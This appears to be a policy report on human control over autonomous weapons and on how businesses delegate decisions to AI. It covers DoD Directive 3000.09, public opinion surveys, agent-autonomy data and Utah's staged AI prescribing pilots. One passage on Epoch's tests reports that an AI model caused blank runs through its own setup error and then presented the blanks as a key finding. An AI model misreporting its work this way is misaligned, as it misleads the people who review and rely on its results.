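Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, makes the case from experience. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. His unit had already taken casualties. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that intercepted radio messages described an enemy closing in on his patrol. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

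He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. He concedes that software might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in controlled airspace, where there is little to confuse them. His objection is to their use in close combat on the ground, where soldiers have to infer from behaviour and context whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that "AI computes; it does not judge", and that more data will not change this.

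The episode is good evidence about accountability, because the person who made the decision knew he had made it and admitted it within moments. It also shows that a careful officer with several sources of information can still be wrong when they all point the same way.

The firefight is much weaker evidence that people judge better than machines, since a person made the mistake. A machine with the same reports might have fired too, or it might have identified the position as friendly. One firefight cannot show how often either would be wrong. To find out, researchers would have to compare many decisions by soldiers and machines under similar conditions, and count the cases in which holding fire got soldiers killed.

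### The moral argument: people are not items to sort

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes. Stop Killer Robots argues that a weapon that processes people through sensors reduces them to objects. On this view, a person about to be killed is owed at least the attention of another person who understands what killing means. Unlike arguments that these weapons can't reliably recognize targets, this objection does not weaken as software improves.

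One reply is that victims care more about error rates than about how much the attacker understands. If 6 per cent of the people soldiers attacked were civilians hit by mistake, and a machine would cut this to 2 per cent, a villager could reasonably prefer the machine. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that a ban would be counterproductive, because well-designed weapons in experienced hands could advance the aims of the people who want to ban them. Bo disputes the premise that machines will be so much more accurate.

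Even if autonomous weapons make errors at a lower rate than soldiers, the number of attacks also matters. If soldiers attack 200 people with a 6 per cent error rate, they wrongly kill 12. If automation lets the same force attack 1,000 people with a 2 per cent error rate, it wrongly kills 20. *Crimes of Dispassion* bases this concern on the systematic violence of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Autonomous weapons need not be used that way, and a faster campaign might end a war sooner. But anyone who defends them by their error rate should also say how many more attacks they would make possible.

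The moral argument also does not fit well with the rules its supporters propose. The ICRC would forbid a machine to select a soldier on foot as a target but would allow it to select a tank with a crew of four inside. Its legal reasons are that a tank is easier to distinguish from civilian objects and that its status as a military target rarely changes. There is also a precedent in the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. Neither the legal reasons nor the precedent explains why being killed by a machine's sorting procedure is less degrading for people inside a vehicle. Someone who takes the moral argument as absolute should want to protect the tank crew too, which would require a far broader ban.

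### What people in nine countries accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how widely the public shares these objections. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

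| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommends evacuation routes during combat | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The gap was widest in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan. Support also fell as automation increased, and removing the human reduced it more when the use was lethal. The system that destroys enemy units by itself was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

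Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents rejected machine killing on principle. Those who did were less favourable than others to the fully autonomous lethal system, but no less favourable to military AI overall. Believing that AI benefits society predicted support much better than this objection did, even for the lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it.

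These results suggest that people are uneasy about autonomous killing, but they do not show the firm majority against it that campaigners often cite. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) reports Ipsos surveys from 2019 and 2020 in which more than three in five people opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The difference does not prove that opinion has softened, because opposing a weapon's development is not the same as rating how appropriate the weapon is. The new survey also called the lethal system a "defense system", which probably made it more acceptable. It used only one example for each combination of lethality and automation, so some of the differences may be due to the examples chosen. The sample did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

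### The price in speed, and the exception for incoming missiles

Requiring a person to approve each attack adds that person's time to the decision. If an operator needs ten seconds to check a target, checking one for each of ten drones takes 100 seconds, while drones that select their own targets could all strike at once. More operators would reduce the delay but take soldiers from other work. Approval also requires a link to the drone, so an enemy who jams the radio can prevent an attack. The ICRC accepts disadvantages of this kind. It wants a weapon to destroy or neutralise itself when necessary if nobody can supervise it or switch it off in time.

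Requiring human control would mainly hinder attacks on people and on ordinary vehicles in military use, and would hinder missile defence much less. Guns like the Phalanx already largely fit the ICRC's proposed limits, since they fire at military objects, usually with no civilians present and an operator able to intervene. Stop Killer Robots' present policy also does not rule them out, provided that people keep meaningful control over where and for how long they operate. The group's 2018 demand for control over individual attacks would be harder to meet when a missile is six seconds away, unless switching on the gun counts as control over each burst.

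This exception is consistent with the legal argument, because a missile over open water needs little interpretation and has no one inside. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the urgent problem is the spread of modern AI beyond the bounded settings of older autonomous systems. But missile defence also carries the danger. In a reply to the case against autonomous weapons, Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that American Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. A Pentagon review found failures in identification, procedures, displays and software, and in how much operators trusted the system. Restricting the batteries to military targets would not have saved the crews, because they were flying military aircraft.

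## The case for setting human control task by task

An army may use AI to order spare parts, search satellite images, plan a campaign and shoot down missiles. Supporters of task-by-task control doubt that one rule can suit all of these uses. Approving every order for a truck's oil filter would waste an officer's time, while leaving a campaign plan to software would hand over choices that belong to political leaders. The ICRC's proposals partly take this approach, since they would treat a gun at sea differently from a drone searching a province. Both a theory and a government policy support the full version of the view, which covers all military work.

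### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use a theory from economics that divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They match these to the four steps of the decision cycle. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where the tank will be tomorrow. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth. In the air-defence calculation used earlier, the probability *p* that an object is a threat is a prediction, while *W* and *M*, which measure how bad a wrongful engagement and a miss would be, are judgments.

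Machine learning has made prediction easier. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) expect this to make judgment and good data more valuable, just as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter. They warn that armies at war may be short of both good data and judgment, and conclude that AI will make people more important in war.

Suppose, for example, that one truck in a hundred on a road carries ammunition and the rest are civilian. If a wrongful strike is as bad as a miss, an officer should strike only when the chance that a truck carries ammunition is above 50 per cent. If a wrongful strike is five times as bad, the threshold is 83 per cent. An officer who cannot tell the trucks apart should leave them all alone in either case, because each has only a 1 per cent chance of carrying ammunition. Then software estimates a 70 per cent chance for one truck. The officer should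 now strike if the two errors are equally bad and hold fire if a wrongful strike is five times as bad, so the decision depends on how bad a wrongful strike is judged to be compared with a miss.

The comparison with bread and butter leaves out a limit to this effect. If the software's identification could be 99.9 per cent certain, both valuations would again lead to the same decision, so very good prediction could eventually make judgment less important for simple identification. Proportionality would still require judgment, because an officer who knows for certain that a strike will destroy the truck and kill two farmers beside it still has to decide whether destroying the truck justifies killing them.

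Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue from history. Industrial machinery took over much of the acting, and digital networks took over much of the observing. Each change created new work elsewhere in the cycle. For example, guided weapons let smaller forces hit targets precisely, but armies then needed larger headquarters and better-educated staff to decide what to hit.

### Four kinds of task

How far a machine can take over depends, in this theory, on how good the data are and how hard the judgment is. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine the two in a table, with an example of each kind of task:

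| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| Difficult judgment | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

Judgment is "defined" when people can say in advance which action to take under which conditions. One choice at the top of an organisation can then govern thousands of cases. Otherwise, somebody has to weigh each case, and authority spreads to people lower down. Goldfarb and Lindsay find both situations in medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, so software could recommend it with little help from a doctor. But treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient's needs, so the doctor should see the software's prediction and then decide.

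The most dangerous combination may be a defined judgment with sparse data, because a machine can follow a clear order without correctly identifying whom it covers. The Patriot batteries that fired on coalition aircraft in 2003 are a partial example. Their crews knew what to do about an enemy missile, but the batteries misidentified friendly aircraft.

When a bank screens card payments, data is plentiful and the judgment is well defined. Customers report payments they did not make, so the bank collects millions of examples with known answers, and it can estimate what it costs to block a genuine payment or allow a fraudulent one. Software can therefore decide on each payment by itself. The same bank may also face a decision in the opposite corner of the table, such as whether to close the account of a charity that sends money to a war zone. Such cases are rare, the bank may never learn whether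 its suspicion was right, and reasonable people disagree about how much relief work should be lost to avoid a small risk of funding fighters.

A military task's place in the table can change while the task is under way. Suppose a drone unit has orders to destroy ammunition trucks on roads behind the front, unless civilians are nearby. The unit's software has learned from thousands of images of the enemy's trucks, and the order is clear, so the task at first resembles screening payments. Then the enemy starts carrying ammunition in bakery vans. The software still scores vehicles, but its training on trucks is of little use for judging vans, so the task now carries the risk of targeting error. If the vans start parking beside a market, someone also has to weigh shoppers' lives against the value of destroying the ammunition.

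Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to adapt, because an enemy who faces a machine that solves one problem well has a reason to change the problem. A level of control that was right when the army bought the system may therefore be wrong a month later, even if neither the software nor the order has changed.

Missile attacks on warships are rare, but the Phalanx can work with few examples because speed and course identify a missile so well. Simply counting examples would wrongly put it among the risky tasks. Reading the table's columns therefore requires judging whether the evidence supports a reliable prediction, however many records there are.

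### What better models change

In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay could describe nearly all of AI's impressive achievements, from translating text to winning at Go, as prediction. They saw little progress towards automating the human mind as a whole. AI models in 2026 reason through long problems, draft plans and use other software to carry them out, and the Pentagon's Agent Network project is to apply such agents to campaign planning.

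The abilities of current AI models clearly weaken the theory's claims about prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay placed planning among the tasks in which people must work hard to guide and audit the machine, but a current model can compare dozens of plans and identify the assumptions behind each. Because its training covered a vast range of material, it can often handle a task with only a few examples, so fewer tasks now belong in the "sparse data" category. Some still do, since a model cannot work out what is inside a closed van without information from a sensor or informant.

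One claim about judgment has become harder to maintain. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that machines lack any understanding of why their predictions matter, but a model given a commander's orders, the rules of engagement and a record of past decisions may now predict quite well what the commander would choose, and explain why. To that extent, judgment can itself be predicted. Leaders can also give such a model instructions in ordinary language, with purposes and exceptions, whereas older software needed an exact rule. They may therefore be able to define in advance some judgments that were once too subtle, which strengthens Santoro's case for settling the balance of errors before the fighting starts.

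The other claim is that a person with authority has to decide what outcomes are worth. Better models do not weaken this claim. A model may correctly predict that a defence minister would accept five civilian deaths to destroy a missile launcher, but the minister has still not accepted them and cannot fairly be held responsible for a choice based on a guess about their views. The prediction is also hard to check, because inspecting the site after a strike can show what a truck was carrying but not whether destroying a launcher was worth five lives.

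The theory therefore holds in a narrower form. Its economic forecast was that armies would need more human judgment as prediction became easier. That now depends partly on whether governments insist on making these choices themselves. A government willing to act on a model's estimate of its values could employ fewer people to make judgments, even if it shouldn't.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

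American policy sets control by task without using the economists' terms. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It says that weapons with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". "Judgment" presumably has its everyday meaning here, which includes identifying a target as well as deciding what destroying it would be worth.

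Other requirements are more concrete. The armed services must test each weapon under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Its controls must show what it is doing and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram its AI quickly, and must retest the weapon when its software changes.

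Under the directive, the services are to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The directive specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. In this report's terms, the standard covers both misses and wrongful engagements.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the fielding decision. The following invented examples show which weapons need this review:

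| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a tank that an operator chose | No | The weapon is only semi-autonomous |
| A warship's gun fires at incoming missiles under supervision | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects |
| An automatic jammer disrupts an enemy radar | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against an object |
| A drone searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes | No operator chose a particular tank |
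| A sentry gun selects and fires at people near a base | Yes | The exemption for defending bases covers only objects |

A weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the particular tank or formation of tanks it will attack. Choosing only a model of tank is not enough, because the weapon then selects which tanks of that model to attack.

A weapon that has passed the review needs another if a change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it outside what the officials approved. This could conflict with Hegseth's wish to field new commercial models within 30 days, because if a weapon relied on such a model, each replacement might require a fresh review.

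None of this requires a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in the policy, and the revised text does not add it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Defense Department official still says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". A Phalanx on automatic is a counterexample, since no one approves its individual shots.

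The directive agrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay's table on missile defence, where the evidence is usually good and the judgment easy to define. It matches the table less closely elsewhere. It sorts weapons by target, setting, supervision and type of force, and does not directly address data quality until the testing stage. It also leaves out cyber weapons, mines and any system that is not itself a weapon. Software that recommends targets to an officer may therefore fall outside the directive, even when the software has done most of the choosing.

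### A revision that has not appeared

By early December, three months after the deadline in NSPM-11, the Pentagon had published no update to the directive, so outsiders could not tell what, if anything, had changed. The White House order gives few clues. It calls for a yearly review and for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but its instruction on the directive does not mention how much human judgment a weapon should allow.

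Planners working on the Autonomous Warfare Command set themselves a deadline of 4 December to send guidance to the forces, according to Vincent. The services may therefore be planning around autonomous weapons before they know which rules will govern the weapons.

Much of the debate over the revision concerns definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that people take "autonomous weapon" to mean a drone or missile, when increasingly the software that commands many drones at once chooses the targets. Bondar and Mande would count any software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing terms.

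The wider definition would close a gap. If one program assigns targets to 50 drones, reviewing each drone separately would miss that program. But the definition would still not cover software that only recommends targets, because an officer formally selects the target, even if the officer reviews the recommendation only briefly.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine combat veteran, worries more about haste. In a letter to Hegseth obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he warns that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might then restrict the use of the bases. He adds that an enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Even someone indifferent to the ethics of autonomous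 weapons could accept this military argument for careful review.

### From control to command

In the Australian proposal *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They want the person to set a mission and its limits, and the machine to choose how to carry it out.

Their model is *mission command*, which the Prussian army developed about 150 years ago and NATO has adopted as its general approach. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. The commander also assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors what happens. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use, treats control more narrowly than command, as overseeing how subordinates carry out orders.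 Command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, which a commander keeps even when subordinates choose the method.

A commander might order a group of armed drones to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a bridge before dawn. The drones must not fire into the village on the near bank, and must ask for instructions if civilians approach. They choose their own positions and strikes, while the commander watches and can recall them. If every use of force needed a human decision, the commander would instead have to approve each strike.

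The comparison with human subordinates is useful but incomplete. If friendly soldiers fled towards the bridge in captured enemy trucks at three in the morning, a lieutenant who recognised them would know without being told that the order did not apply. The drones would hold fire only if somebody had foreseen the situation or their software correctly inferred the order's purpose. A commander also learns to trust a lieutenant by working with them, and a court can punish a lieutenant who ignores an order. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, answering "yes and no" to several of their questions about whether machines can meet the principles of mission command.

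Meaningful human command also sets no standard for how tight the limits must be. A commander following Hepworth and colleagues' model could set limits as strict as the ICRC's or much looser ones. The idea describes at what point a person should decide, so armies would still need other rules for what that person may decide.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, would let human control vary between tasks and also shift during an operation as the tempo, the uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. People would be in the loop for decisions that might escalate a conflict, on the loop when the machine has to act quickly, and "near the loop" when shaping its aims and thresholds.

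That fits the example of the bakery vans, where the right level of control changed mid-task. But Annett's criteria can conflict. If missiles appear to be heading for a capital city, the shortage of time favours letting a machine respond, while the danger of starting a larger war favours a human decision. A commander needs to know beforehand which consideration takes priority, since there will be no time to debate it.

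### Can "appropriate" justify anything?

Critics object that a standard which varies with the task can end up requiring nothing, because any official who wants a weapon can call its level of human judgment appropriate. The Pentagon's last revision of the directive lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart for approvals, but Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that it still did not forbid any autonomous weapon. Allies use similar language. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

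The record gives critics more reason for suspicion. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that as of 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or program offices may have designed and labelled their weapons to fit the exemptions. Outsiders would struggle to find out which, because a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and a government that regards AI as a race may consider many needs urgent. Hegseth's January memo already requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets as a hint that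 he would reconsider older restraints.

Defenders can reply that the directive does not rely on the word "appropriate" alone. A weapon also fails the directive if it cannot stay within its intended area or if its operators cannot switch it off. Program offices must document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, which gives auditors a record to examine. The law also often relies on flexible terms, such as the "reasonable care" required of drivers and the "feasible precautions" required of attackers. A fixed rule would either stop a ship from defending itself or permit too much in a crowded street.

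The reply is right that flexible standards can work, but "reasonable care" has a fairly settled meaning because courts have applied it to thousands of accidents and published their reasons. The Pentagon decides what is "appropriate" in private, so its decisions don't give the word a settled public meaning. Under a provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Some people outside the Pentagon would then know when it waives the review, but they would learn nothing about weapons that were exempt from the start or that passed, and those decisions do most to settle what "appropriate" means. Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Congress to put the revised rules into law, which would at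 least prevent a later secretary from loosening them alone.

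## How businesses hand decisions to AI and what holds them back

Hegseth wants the armed forces to adopt AI as fast as the commercial market does, but most American businesses do not use it yet. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Only 20 to 23 per cent expected to use it six months later.

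Those figures count every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, also weights firms by their number of employees, which raises the share from 18 to 32 per cent. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share is 50 to 60 per cent. Of the firms that use AI, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. Workers seem to have adopted AI faster than their employers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41 per cent of people reported using generative AI for work in November 2025.

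None of these surveys measures delegation, so a firm whose sales staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets software set its prices. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its AI model, Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often required reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Because these companies are Anthropic's own customers, they probably show committed adopters at their best. Even so, their experience suggests that the Pentagon's 30-day rule covers the easier part of adoption, since a unit can receive a new model in a month without changing how it works.

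### What users let agents do without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the closest thing to a measure of delegation to AI agents, which are models that can act by running code, editing files or sending messages. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, and draws on sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and on nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers built.

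Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, which keeps a human in the loop, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to be moving from approving each action to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed.

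Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so part of the increase may come from users turning approval off. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight, such as the 17 per cent made because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. And people who reach 750 sessions are mostly those for whom the tool has worked well, so the trend may not show that any individual's trust grew. Researchers would have to check the work that experienced users let through to learn whether those users catch the mistakes that matter.

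Among the customers' agents, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were involved less often in the hardest tasks (67 per cent of actions) than in the simplest (87 per cent), perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

Claude itself made these classifications and could not see any review that happened later in a customer's own systems. Nearly half of the actions were software work, where mistakes do less harm than in most work because a programmer can test a change and undo it. The figures therefore mostly describe how much people delegate when mistakes are easy to find and reverse.

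### Why people still check the work

AI models now do some professional work well enough to sell, but not reliably. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, about twice that of the next best models in its table. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent.

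The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and grades them as it would an employee. In October 2026 the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure, because a person still has to find and fix the rest. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in an experiment, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. A hurried reviewer could easily have believed it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November and again none met the standard.

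Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch has partly automated that one job and dropped it from the test.

The time a business saves by delegating a job to AI depends heavily on how often the AI succeeds. In an invented example, a job takes a person 60 minutes, checking the machine's version takes 20, and a failed version means doing the whole job by hand. If the machine succeeds 41 per cent of the time, the average job takes 20 + 0.59 × 60, or about 55 minutes, a saving of only 5 minutes. If it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the average falls to 23 minutes, 20 of which are spent checking. As software improves, checking takes up most of the remaining time, just as the officer's decision became a larger share of the faster decision cycle. A manager who wants to save more time will therefore look at the check next.

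### Releasing an AI prescriber in stages

Utah is testing a gradual way to reduce checking. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. After 10 to 15 minutes, they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

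The system may choose only from a short list of low-risk treatments applied to the skin. It may not prescribe pills, and it must block or pass to a person anyone who is pregnant, under 18 or severely affected, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Oversight then loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes:

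| Patients | Minimum time | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Four weeks | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to 500 | Eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | None given | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

Nolla stays at its current stage unless it has 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A severe adverse event at any stage pauses its independent prescribing and brings back full review by physicians.

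Reviewing cases after the fact gives a physician less control than being on the loop. A physician who reads Monday's case on Friday cannot stop the prescription, but can call the patient and end the treatment. This works because a few days of the wrong acne cream rarely do lasting harm. The state office applies the same reasoning more generally, requiring more evidence the worse an error would be and the harder it would be to undo.

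The size of each stage also limits what it can reveal. If a treatment seriously harms a fraction *r* of patients, the chance that *n* patients pass without a single case is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a harm strikes one patient in 200, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 100 patients will show it, and an 8 per cent chance that none of 500 will. A harm that strikes one in 10,000 would probably not appear in either group. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests help find errors of diagnosis but are less useful for learning what happens to patients who take the medicine.

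Other Utah pilots renew prescriptions that a doctor has written. The Utah Department of Commerce requires one, run by Legion Health, to agree with physicians on over 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and over 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Another, run by Doctronic, could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines. Under the old rule, a run of easy renewals could have let the system act independently on drugs whose renewals physicians had hardly checked.

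The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot in April and complained that it had learned of the agreement late. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the AI office declined to suspend the pilot, saying the system was operating safely. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) warns that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This fairly describes Nolla's last stage, in which a wrong prescription that produces no complaint has a 90 per cent chance of being left out of the monthly sample. High agreement between the system and physicians also cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

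Nolla's pilot is only two months old, too early to know whether the method works. Its design is relevant here because a machine is allowed to act alone on one narrow task only after good results, and loses that permission after a serious failure. The first two stages take at least twelve weeks, so a military force that wanted this kind of evidence before letting each new model act alone could not gather it within Hegseth's 30 days.

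### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty installation of ordinary trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the causes in a 2013 order.

The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code to take part. The code went into Knight's router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. It reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

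In the last days of July a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending trades because it received no signal that the orders were complete. Over about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the router made four million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

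People could have intervened throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm did not treat such messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, engineers searched for the fault while the router kept running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

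The engineers' intervention demonstrably made things worse, which makes this case better evidence for Hill and Gerras's worry about improvising in a fast system than most of what they cite. But it doesn't show that Knight should have kept people out. The account that collected the stray positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. An automatic stop there would have given the engineers plenty of time to look for the cause.

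### How exchanges buy time

Stock exchanges use automatic stops of this kind, called circuit breakers. In the United States, all share trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. Separate rules pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price moves too far too fast.

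Even a very short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in a major index contract for five seconds. According to the joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, selling pressure eased during the pause and prices soon began to recover.

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices cross a limit that people chose in calmer conditions, so nobody has to notice the problem first. Because it stops everyone at once, no trader loses to a faster rival by pausing to think. The wait is usually tolerable because most investors can hold a share for another 15 minutes.

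The limits can be badly chosen. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had twice ended the day's trading. Its regulator concluded that investors had rushed to sell before the halt. Circuit breakers also respond to prices across a market, so they do little for a firm like Knight, which needed a limit on its own positions to protect it from its own software.

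### What makes a firm keep its checks

A firm has a financial reason to keep a check when the errors it prevents would cost the firm more than the check does. If a check costs $2 a case and catches one error in every 1,000 cases, the firm pays $2,000 for each error caught. Suppose each error does $10,000 of harm to a customer but costs the firm only $1,000. The firm would save money by dropping the check, even though the check prevents harm to customers worth five times its cost.

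Liability law narrows that gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm. In the Utah pilots, a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, patients keep their right to sue, and companies may not broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled how to divide the blame between the physician and the company, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

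Utah also requires companies to insure against harm from AI, or show that they can cover it themselves, before they enrol a patient. An insurer that inspects a company's records has a reason to charge more when the company drops its checks, but a company that covers its own losses has no insurer monitoring it. A company with a damaged reputation can lose customers before a court or an insurer acts. Several large brokers stopped sending orders to Knight as soon as its trouble became known. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, far less than the firm's trading loss.

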